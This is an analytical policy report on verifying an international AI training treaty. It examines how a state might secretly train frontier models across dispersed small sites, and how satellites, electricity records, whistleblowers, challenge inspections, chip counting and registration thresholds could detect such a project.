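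The simulation also assumes that a violator has all the text it needs. Rahman says the largest runs would need "tens of trillions of unique tokens", more than anyone has assembled from the open web. The shortage looks worse than that, because dividing the throughput of the 10²⁶ FLOP case by six operations per weight gives about 235 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Marin planned to use. The violator would have to train on the same text many times or generate synthetic text. A model learns less from each repetition, and χ doesn't account for this. The 10²⁵ FLOP case needs about 29 trillion tokens, which would be much easier to obtain.

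That case seems plausible on other grounds too. It needs 34 copies of a model with 160 billion weights, roughly twice as many copies and twice as many weights as in the Covenant-72B run. A well-funded and determined state could probably do it.

The losses from dispersal help inspectors, because a violator needs more sites to make up for them. Parshall's table of random inspections used site counts that match training without these losses: 13 sites of 16 chips for 10²⁵ FLOP and 131 for 10²⁶. With Rahman's counts of 34 and 4,706 sites, the visits needed each year for a 95% chance of finding at least one site fall from about 24,000 to 10,000 for the smaller run, and from about 2,650 to 75 for the larger. The drop to 75 applies only if the violator is limited to slow connections.

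### Could the result match the frontier?

Rahman's figures don't support the paper's conclusion that distributed training can pass every proposed threshold and produce models "as capable as current frontier models", even on sites too small to register. The best model in the table is equivalent to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of well-balanced training, about the amount used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. This is a third of the estimate for GPT-5 and about a twenty-fourth of the estimate for Grok 4. The table also stops at 10²⁶ FLOP, below the 10²⁷ at which two of the draft treaties set their ban, though those two would leave much larger clusters unregistered.

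Rahman's reply on quality is that χ is too harsh on moderate overtraining, since developers often train small models on more text than the balance suggests because small models are cheaper to run. But the model in the 10²⁶ FLOP case gets 51 times the balanced amount of text, which isn't moderate. Better algorithms would make the violator's model more capable than GPT-4, but they would make everyone else's models more capable too.

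A stronger defence is that it may be better to compare a secret model with the legal limit than with today's frontier. If the strictest draft were in force and working, nobody could legally train a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP. A secret model equivalent to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be 21 times the limit, and even the $31 million version would be six times the limit. A violator could therefore get ahead of everyone who complied without matching the best companies of 2026.

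The simulated violator is also more constrained than a state would be. The 20 data centres in the earlier example, with 5,000 H100s each, would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip. Even if dispersal wasted as much as it does in Rahman's 34-site case, the effective compute would be nearly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the same as Grok 4's. Sites of that size have enough memory for a large model, so most of the quality penalty would disappear. At Rahman's prices, the hardware would cost about $5 billion, a third more than the hardware for the 4,706 tiny sites, and would provide more than 20 times as much effective compute.

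A state could probably reach the 2025 frontier by distributing training across medium-sized sites, which it would have to hide from satellites and inspectors, but not by using thousands of sites below the registration threshold. Sites that small would make a 10²⁶ FLOP run much more expensive. Under Rahman's assumptions about chip speed, a single site could do the same run with about 2,000 H100s for $100 million, so dispersal raises the cost almost fortyfold. For a model of equal quality, the cost rises about 180-fold, which is more than the hundredfold increase that Scher and Thiergart want from verification. At 10²⁵ FLOP, Rahman estimates that dispersal raises the cost only about threefold, which a state could easily afford.

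### What changed after 2025

In 2025 several researchers thought policymakers had little to fear from training spread across many sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quoted Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that the worries were overstated because only about a dozen companies owned enough data centres, and each site would still be too big to keep secret. Even if the sites were small enough, they argued, connecting them would take so much fibre-optic cable that the construction would reveal them. The largest model trained with DiLoCo by then had 10 billion weights.

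Later evidence has weakened the argument that training across many small sites would require new cables. Covenant-72B needed none, and Rahman estimates that a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need less than 40 megabits per second at each 16-chip site, which is below the average upload speed of an American home connection. A bigger site would need more bandwidth because it finishes its steps sooner and has more data to send. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a 5,000-chip site would need about 12 gigabits per second, which a single existing fibre can carry. Kryś and colleagues point out that the United States has vast amounts of unused fibre in the ground.

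Heim and Pilz were right about very large runs. Transformer discussed training runs that might need five gigawatts by 2030, and splitting one of those across 6-megawatt sites would take more than 800 sites. Epoch AI's 2025 example was twice as large, a ten-gigawatt network that could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. Rahman describes it as having 23 large data centres and 4,800 kilometres of fibre, which nobody could build in secret. But a treaty that bans runs above 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP has to catch projects thousands of times smaller, and the argument about size doesn't hold for those.

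Their argument about ownership has held up better, at least for companies, because a government can still check what a dozen firms are buying, wherever they put the chips. Such checks help less when the violator is a government that buys its own chips. Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning, which needs even less communication, might make dispersal easier.

Low-communication training hasn't reduced the number of chips a violator needs. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the new methods change how developers can use computing power but don't reduce how much they need, and Rahman's results suggest that small sites need more. By those estimates, a violator needs about 540 chips instead of 200 to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, and 75,000 instead of 2,000 to reach 10²⁶ over slow connections.

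## Could hidden computing sites be found?

Verifiers could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s from satellite images if its owner didn't disguise it. A site with 1,000 looks much like an ordinary commercial building, and disguise would make larger sites hard to find too. The 20 sites of 5,000 chips in the earlier example fall between these sizes, and there is little evidence on whether sites of that size could be found this way. Verifiers would have to combine several kinds of clues to find them, probably including information from people involved in the project.

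### What satellites can see

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually sits outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's analysts search satellite images for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories. They also use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much power the computers draw. Where they had another figure for comparison, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it.

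On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is good coverage for a project that relies mostly on public sources, but the owners of these sites weren't hiding them. The analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or permits, then look for it in images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. To find a secret site, verifiers might have to search a whole country.

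Software can do some of that searching. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built an image classifier to recognise data centres. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten report, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

A physical reason to expect a limit near 10 megawatts is that cooling towers and similar large equipment are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. By contrast, 100 H100s need only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

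Koopmanschap and Barten warn against treating 10 megawatts as a firm limit, because the figure comes from a single study. The study shows that detection is possible at that size, but more effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. Four misses are also very weak evidence, because a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test can't show where in that range detection starts to fail.

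The limit could also be too optimistic. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as computers use more power in the same space. False alarms are another problem, because in a country with millions of commercial buildings, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would leave verifiers with thousands of ordinary buildings to check.

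### Heat, aircraft, electricity and signals

Thermal cameras can show whether a building's computers are running. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because their chips never stop. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. It shows the cooling systems and substations, but the site is one of the largest data centres in the United States, so the image is weak evidence that small ones could be detected. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared promising because heat is difficult to mask, though they accept that a violator could put a site underground or carry its heat away in water.

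Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across and see the sides of a building as well as its roof. That helps most with medium-sized sites, whose cooling equipment is visible but not distinctive. But aircraft need permission to fly over the area, and a state that is hiding a site may refuse it.

Electricity records show how much power a building uses, and when. Most businesses use less at night, whereas a data centre's use stays almost flat. Bitcoin mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories have the same pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency-mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. A power company would notice a 10-megawatt customer, but couldn't tell from the load alone whether it was training AI. A state could also generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least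 100 reactors, the largest of which could power 100,000 H100s.

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, is least useful against a single hidden site, because the chips exchange data over cables inside the building and outsiders can see only occasional downloads and uploads. If the training run is spread across several sites, there is more to intercept, since the sites have to send one another updates over long distances throughout the run. But Rahman notes that this traffic would be encrypted, that a 16-chip site would send less than an average household connection can carry, and that the traffic pattern would be easy to vary. Intercepting the messages of the people who buy the chips and run the project may work better.

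Other sensors detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. They can help with underground sites, which cameras cannot photograph, but someone has to place them nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a whole country.

The next table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's judgements of satellite images, aerial surveys and electricity records. The column headings are site sizes in H100-equivalents.

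| Method and what it requires | Active concealment? | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (no permission needed) | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aerial surveys (access to airspace) | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Electricity records (help from the power company) | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
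| | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The rows for active concealment matter most for a treaty but are the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that verifiers couldn't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They describe active concealment as under-investigated, and nobody has published a test in which one team disguises a data centre and another tries to find it. Wasil and colleagues recommend running such exercises, at least on paper, with one side proposing ways to hide a site and the other ways to find it.

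### The problem of the 6-megawatt site

Scher and Thiergart doubt that verifiers could find a site of 5,000 H100s from its electricity use. Such a site draws about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Research they cite estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, with a plausible range of 335 to 1,325. Koopmanschap and Barten say this estimate is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese facilities.

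Verifiers who identify a building as a data centre from the outside still don't know whether it contains AI chips. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, such as storing files and running websites. AI chips and other servers are cooled differently, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide the difference.

Hidden sites become harder to find as chips become more efficient. The table counts H100-equivalents, but cameras and meters measure heat and power. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in computing per watt. If that continued for three years, a site with the computing capacity of 5,000 H100s would need about 1.5 megawatts instead of 6. That is smaller than the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. A treaty that slowed chip development would slow this trend.

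For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart advise governments to focus on tracking chips and to search for buildings as a supplement. The search is still needed to find chips that a state hid before tracking began.

### Could a state train AI under the sea?

The sea looks like a good place to hide a data center because cold water removes heat cheaply and satellites can't see far below the surface. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, published in September 2026, examines whether a state could train a model underwater on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

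Power and cooling are manageable for an undersea site. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts, and existing undersea cables carry far more. In the first trial of Microsoft's Project Natick, which put servers in sealed steel capsules on the seabed, cooling took only 3% of the power. The site would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, spread over 2 to 9 hectares. Nobody has built anything close to that size. Microsoft's larger trial used 240 kilowatts, and a partly submerged Chinese data centre near Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

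Maintenance is the main obstacle to an underwater site. Microsoft's underwater servers failed an eighth as often as similar servers on land, but nobody could repair one without raising the whole capsule. Training also depends on thousands of optical connections that someone has to unplug, clean or replace by hand, and sealing them in a capsule doesn't make them much more reliable. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. A state could install many spare parts and route data around the broken ones, but this would take a lot of money and time.

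Once the site was running, verifiers would struggle to detect it from a distance. In most coastal waters, currents would dilute the heat until the change at the surface was smaller than natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5 °C, though the surface of a calm lake might warm by about 0.7 °C or more. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the site's transformers, but they would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres, which usually means inside the suspected state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so verifiers would need a sonar survey to confirm the source.

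Construction is much more visible. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables the site would need. Satellites can track these ships, detect when one turns off its transponder, and monitor the few shipyards able to build the capsules. Repair ships would also have to keep returning to the same spot. This surveillance could still miss a cable that a state laid before the treaty began or passed off as part of a commercial project.

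The study concludes that a state could hide chips much more easily in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract no attention, than on the seabed. Verifiers therefore have more reason to worry about such buildings.

### People who know about the project

Smaller sites are less visible, but a violator would need more of them, and more sites usually require more people to install and maintain the equipment. Rahman points out that any of these people could report the project.

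At Meta's failure rate of about one breakdown for every 50,000 hours of chip time, Rahman's 34-site network would have about 190 breakdowns in two years, and the network of 4,706 sites would have about 27,000, or 36 a day. A single large site with the same number of chips would have just as many, but repairs at scattered sites need more technicians and more travel, even if many problems need only a remote restart.

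Whistleblower programmes encourage people to report violations. Three informants helped American regulators win a $415 million settlement from the bank Merrill Lynch in 2016, and received $83 million between them, according to Wasil and colleagues. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer such rewards to people who report chip smuggling, and Rahman wants a similar programme for forbidden training runs. An international programme couldn't rely on fines from the guilty government, so other treaty members would have to fund the rewards. Scher and Thiergart say informants also need guaranteed asylum and a way to make contact even under intense state surveillance.

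A simple model shows why large projects are hard to keep secret. If each of N people has a probability q of revealing the project in any year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(N × T)

With 1,000 people, a 0.1% chance per person per year and a two-year project, this gives 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%. With 100 people, it gives only 18%. These values of q are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them.

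A closed state can break several of the model's assumptions. It can tell most workers a cover story, so that N counts only the few who understand what they are working on. It can lower q for everyone at once through surveillance, travel restrictions and threats against relatives. A leak also has to reach the verifiers and convince them. If only one in four did, the chance of a successful leak in the 1,000-person example would fall to 39%.

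The Soviet biological weapons programme gives a crude check on q. If the share of staff who knew its purpose was the same across the programme as at the Vector institute, about 430 of the programme's 60,000 staff knew. One decisive defection in 17 years then implies a yearly rate of about 0.014% per informed person. At that rate, there would be a 24% chance that at least one of 1,000 informed people would leak within two years. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because the programme didn't have 60,000 staff throughout, but 0.1% looks too high for a state with that much control over its people.

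Scher and Thiergart recommend a right to interview AI staff on neutral ground, with guarantees for the staff's safety, so that verifiers don't have to wait for volunteers. People who work only at a hidden site would not be on the interview list, but their former colleagues at declared laboratories might know that they had left and where they had gone.

Verifiers could also track researchers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to advanced AI or chip-making, so verifiers could check periodically that those people are still doing what their employers say. Such checks would seriously intrude on people who had done nothing wrong, and governments might refuse to hand over lists of their best scientists. The method would work less well if AI agents replaced much of the expert staff, and it wouldn't cover the electricians and technicians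 who maintain small sites.

### How weak clues add up

None of these clues proves much alone, but a building that shows several of them deserves attention. Wasil and colleagues compare combining methods of detection to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others.

For example, suppose that 20 of a country's 30,000 possible buildings contain hidden chips. Verifiers have three tests, such as satellite images, electricity records and purchase records. Each test flags 80% of the guilty buildings and 5% of the innocent ones:

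- **One test.** Verifiers flag 16 guilty buildings and about 1,500 innocent ones.
- **All three tests, if independent.** About 10 guilty buildings fail all three (20 × 0.8³), along with about 4 innocent ones (29,980 × 0.05³).

The three tests together miss more hidden sites than one test does, but they cut the list of suspect buildings from 1,500 to 14. Finding half of the sites would be more than enough to expose the project.

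Combining tests helps only if they wrongly flag buildings for different reasons. A bitcoin mine has large cooling units, gives off a lot of heat and uses the same amount of power day and night, so tests for those three features would probably all flag it. In the extreme case, every test flags the same 1,500 innocent buildings, and verifiers can't rule any of them out by adding more tests.

Satellites and aircraft look at the outside of a building, so one good disguise defeats both. Koopmanschap and Barten consider visual and electrical evidence independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. That seems right for a private violator, but a government could disguise the building and alter the electricity records as part of the same plan. Verifiers might then mistake two falsified results for independent evidence that the site is innocent.

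Verifiers should therefore look for sources of evidence that the suspected state can't control all at once. Satellites belong to other countries, a foreign chip-maker keeps its own sales records, and a defector may know things the government never wrote down. Rahman thinks purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars are easy to detect when private companies make them in a market economy. A state can hide its spending more easily, but it can't alter a foreign supplier's records.

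### What a challenge inspection adds

Satellites and electricity meters cannot reliably tell AI chips from ordinary computers, so someone eventually has to look inside a suspicious building, where an inspector in the server room can identify them. In a challenge inspection, a treaty party names a site it suspects and inspectors visit at short notice. Wasil and colleagues take the idea from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can carry out such visits under the chemical weapons ban.

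The other methods make these visits practical by reducing their number. In the three-test example, inspectors would visit 14 buildings and find chips in 10 of them. With one test, they would have to visit more than 1,500 buildings, and most of the owners would be innocent companies worried about their trade secrets.

Inspecting one site can also lead to others, as Rahman expects. Serial numbers could identify the shipment the chips came from, network equipment might record which other computers the site contacted, and inspectors could question the staff. The model might also be evidence, since a small site must have had help if its model is far beyond what its own chips could have trained.

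In the earlier example of 20 sites, the verifiers had an 88% chance of finding at least one but only a 32% chance of finding three. If inspecting one discovered site could prove a violation, the relevant figure would be 88%.

Rahman advises inspectors to coordinate their visits across the suspected network rather than go to one site after another, because newer training methods allow a run to continue when some sites drop out. Visiting one site first would also warn the people running the others. But coordinated visits need more inspectors, and the verifiers must already have a good idea of where several sites are.

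A state can still refuse inspectors entry on grounds of military secrecy, or delay them at the gate while it removes the chips. One or two lorries can carry a thousand chips. These are good reasons to rate challenge inspections as only moderately effective against states, as Rahman does. A treaty could reduce the problem by setting a deadline for access and treating refusal as a violation in itself. Satellites could watch the exits in the meantime, so a state that removed its chips would at least risk being seen.

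## Which chips must be counted, and how small a cluster must be registered?

Scher and Thiergart would base a treaty mainly on tracking chips, because verifiers who count chips can at least estimate how many are missing, while those who search for hidden buildings never know whether they have found them all.

- **Small sites are hard to see.** A state that already has the chips could probably hide 5,000 of them at a time. Searching for buildings might be enough if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.
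- **The treaty restricts what chips do.** If states had to declare every data centre above 5 megawatts, the list would include hundreds or thousands of sites. Most would have no AI chips, and some would run classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would only be looking for AI chips anyway.
- **Few factories make them.** Fewer than 20 plants in the world produce advanced AI chips.

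The last reason is the strongest for new chips, but it doesn't help with the millions that factories have already sold.

### How a count would work

Under the strictest draft treaty, everyone who owns a cluster above the registration threshold first reports it to their government, which passes the list to the coalition. The government compares these reports with the sales records of chip makers such as NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei, and of companies such as Dell and Supermicro that build the chips into servers. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records. Scher and colleagues expect the comparison to expose some state projects too, because even a classified programme has probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point.

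The next step is to consolidate the chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where they are, with added cameras and guards. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 move to a shared, monitored facility, where their owners can still use them remotely. Governments could encourage this by buying chips outright or subsidising electricity. They could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to check a random sample of chips against their serial numbers, with cameras covering the exits.

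An appendix to the draft sets out how quickly clusters would come under monitoring:

| Clusters larger than | Monitored by |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | Day 10 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | Day 100 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Year 2 |

The main text of the draft is stricter and gives states 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips. The slower schedule seems more realistic, but for most of two years it would let a government explain an unregistered cluster of 50 chips as one it hadn't found yet. Two years is also about the length of the longest secret training run that Rahman thinks worthwhile.

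New chips are easier to track. Monitoring would begin at the factories that make the processors and their memory, and continue through packaging, testing and delivery until the chips are running in a declared facility. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving the plants and sometimes X-ray them. Chips are harder to judge from the outside than missiles, though today's AI chips stand out for their large amount of fast memory.

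Under the draft treaty, members could normally sell chips to one another, but they could sell chip-making machinery only if both the United States and China consented. A chip is useful for a few years, whereas a chip factory could supply a state long after that state had left the treaty.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Servers could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number must come from within 1,500 kilometres. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

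The result is imprecise, which can be an advantage because a government may be willing to let its rivals know which region a chip is in, but not which building. Inspectors also don't have to visit every chip each time they check it.

The weak point is the secret key, because anyone who extracted it could have another device answer from the declared location while the real chip was elsewhere. NVIDIA's H100 has a suitable key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be safe from a highly capable state. They estimate that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. A separate security processor, fitted to existing chips in a tamper-proof case, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

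*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a slower estimate, in which security mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be present in enough chips. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to start with cameras and inspectors.

Rahman points out that if many chips stopped reporting at once, that would be a warning sign. This warning is reliable only if nearly all chips take part. Newer training methods can combine different kinds of chips, so a violator could add old, untracked chips to newer ones. Location checks also can't reveal a chip that was never in the system.

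### Can the books balance?

Epoch AI has made a rough count from public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures almost certainly measure computing power in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. One Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The stock has grown since the end of 2025.

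Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents not traced to a particular company, 1.12 million had Chinese owners and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

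But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the source of the ownership figures, relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates and doesn't record who uses the chips. The totals are also uncertain. Epoch AI is most confident about NVIDIA's sales and least confident about the chips Amazon designs, for which it relies largely on indirect evidence.

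Many chips are also not yet running. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months between sale and use, so by its estimate only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The other four million were presumably in transit, in storage or in unfinished data centres. Chips in a warehouse use no power and give off no heat, so if a treaty had taken effect then, inspectors would have had to find a fifth of the stock from paperwork alone.

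Even a small error leaves a lot of computing power. Suppose the count were 99% complete, and the missing chips could work together efficiently:

- 1% of 20.2 million ≈ 200,000 H100-equivalents
- 200,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

A violator who can wait needs far fewer chips. The next table shows how many are needed to finish a training run in 740 days, assuming they run at 40% of their 16-bit speed and dispersal causes no losses.

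| Size of training run | H100s needed | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 39 | 0.0002% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 390 | 0.002% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,900 | 0.02% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 39,000 | 0.2% |

No count could rule out 39 missing chips, but ruling out 39,000 would be difficult but perhaps possible, because a treaty's inspectors would have serial numbers and sales records that Epoch AI doesn't. A count is therefore much more useful for a treaty with a high training threshold than for one with a low threshold. It also becomes harder to rely on as the industry grows. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so if the stock doubled, the same percentage error would hide twice as many.

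Spreading a secret training run across many small sites makes it easier to detect by counting chips, because dispersal wastes computing power and the violator needs more chips to compensate. On Rahman's estimates, a violator limited to 16-chip sites with slow connections needs about 75,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 0.4% of the stock, nearly 20 times the share in the table. A count that couldn't detect the chips bought for an efficient secret data centre might still detect the larger purchase needed for a dispersed run.

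### How chips escape the count

**Smuggling.** American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but as Ansari notes, they provide no way to check who ends up using a chip or whether it has passed through a third country. Scher and colleagues write that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They cite no source, and the range is too wide for verification to rely on. At the upper end, smuggled chips would nearly equal the total Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners. Even 100,000 H100s in one place could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

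Barnett points out that smuggled chips often lack the financial and supply records that would let investigators trace them. Scher and colleagues suggest watching repair shops and resellers and running sting operations. These methods suit a government that wants to catch smugglers, but not one that is buying from them. Compensation might persuade some private owners to hand in their chips if they didn't expect to be punished for having them.

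Export controls keep most chips in fewer countries, which Scher and Thiergart think would make a future treaty easier to verify. But the controls also encourage an illegal trade whose participants have strong reasons to destroy the records that verifiers would later need.

**Stockpiling.** Treaty negotiations can take years and are hard to keep secret, so they could prompt the advance buying that Barnett warns about. Scher and colleagues want governments to start monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before a treaty takes effect. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart recommended that governments start tracking H100 resales immediately.

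A hidden stock of chips would eventually wear out, and tracking new chips would make it hard to replace. But it might stay useful for longer than chips do today. Companies now replace working chips because better ones come out, and a treaty that stopped hardware progress would remove that reason.

For military data centres and other sensitive sites, the strictest draft compromises by using more automated monitoring and giving foreign inspectors less access. This could make the treaty acceptable to armed forces, but it weakens the chip count where a government has the most freedom to hide things. Barnett adds that honest states face the same problem, because a state with no secret chips still has to prove that to its rivals.

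Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. If the training threshold fell far enough, a violator could use simpler chips, and a secret factory would become more practical. Even then, the factory would be easier to find than the small sites housing its chips.

A declared factory in the violator's own territory may be a bigger worry. Scher and colleagues note that China's emerging supply chain already makes some notable AI chips. Inspectors there would depend on the host government for access and might have to take its word for how many chips had failed testing. Monitoring several stages of production would help, because the number of finished chips should match the processors and memory that went into them. The draft also lets the coalition cap annual production, which would limit how many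 chips a state could gain if it seized its own factories and left the agreement.

### Why 16 chips?

A violator can spread a forbidden training run across any clusters that the treaty leaves unregistered, so the registration threshold needs to be lower than it would be if every violator used one big data centre. A lower threshold forces the violator to use more sites, each with less power and memory.

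Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents as a compromise. One unregistered cluster of that size is of little use for breaking the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because the run would take five years with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of the chips' rated speed, and two years even with 8-bit arithmetic at 50%. Very few individuals own that many H100s. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, because smaller clusters are harder to find, but Scher and colleagues accept that the coalition might have to lower it, perhaps to eight.

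The draft originally measured a cluster only by its speed. A training run also needs memory, and some chips have far more memory relative to their speed than others. Rahman's example is NVIDIA's older A100. Fifty A100s count as 15.8 H100-equivalents, just under the limit, but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s. At Rahman's prices, the A100s also cost less, at $350,000 compared with $400,000 for the H100s.

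A site's memory limits the size of the model it can train. In Rahman's simulations, training takes about 14 to 16 bytes of memory for each weight. A site with 4,000 gigabytes can therefore hold a model of about 250 billion weights, while one with 1,280 gigabytes can hold only about 91 billion. A violator with less memory must train a smaller model or accept a slower run.

The original draft banned joining small clusters together for a forbidden run. But as MIRI explained in April 2026, if inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. The revised draft requires a cluster to be registered if it exceeds either 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. The A100 cluster must therefore be registered, whatever its owner says about its purpose.

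Rahman estimates that the memory limit would mean about five times as many sites and roughly 50% more cost for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, but the two figures seem to rest on different comparisons. The cheapest 10²⁵ FLOP network without the limit has 34 sites and costs $31 million. A 50% increase brings that to $46 million, enough at Rahman's prices for about 57 sites of 16 H100s. Five times as many sites would be 170, at a cost of about $137 million. The 50% therefore probably applies to a run with the same amount of effective computation, and the fivefold increase to a model of the same quality.

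The extra sites matter more than the extra money. If verifiers had an independent 1% chance of finding each site, they would have a 29% chance of finding at least one of 34 sites and an 82% chance of finding at least one of 170.

But the memory limit does not affect some of the violations that Rahman modelled. The two-site network that passes 10²⁴ FLOP and the 4,706-site network that reaches 10²⁶ both use ordinary H100s, with exactly 1,280 gigabytes at each site. The limit mainly affects runs between those sizes, where the cheapest networks use chips with extra memory.

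### What better algorithms do to the threshold

A fixed registration threshold gives less protection every year, because better training methods let the same chips train more capable models. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take about 10²³ in two years. Scher and Thiergart apply the same rate to hardware. In their example, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

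The table shows how long an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now. The rates are Rahman's guess for a world under the treaty, and the lowest and highest in the range that Barnett collects.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1,800 days | 1,200 days | 800 days |
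| 3-fold | 1,800 days | 600 days | 200 days |
| 60-fold | 1,800 days | 30 days | 12 hours |

At the threefold rate, it would take about ten months under the strictest draft before one unregistered cluster could match a 10²⁴ FLOP model in a two-year run. A violator would then no longer need a network of sites. Drafts with higher training thresholds allow more time, though they also leave larger clusters unregistered. The equivalent period is about five and a half years under the proposal by Miotti and colleagues, which bans runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and leaves clusters of up to 100 H100s unregistered. It is a little over three years under Aguirre's, which has the same ban but leaves clusters of up to 1,000 unregistered.

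Yearly averages also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about another innovation on the scale of the transformer, which alone was worth around two years of ordinary progress. Steady threefold progress would give the coalition plenty of warning that its thresholds were becoming unsafe, but a breakthrough might give very little.

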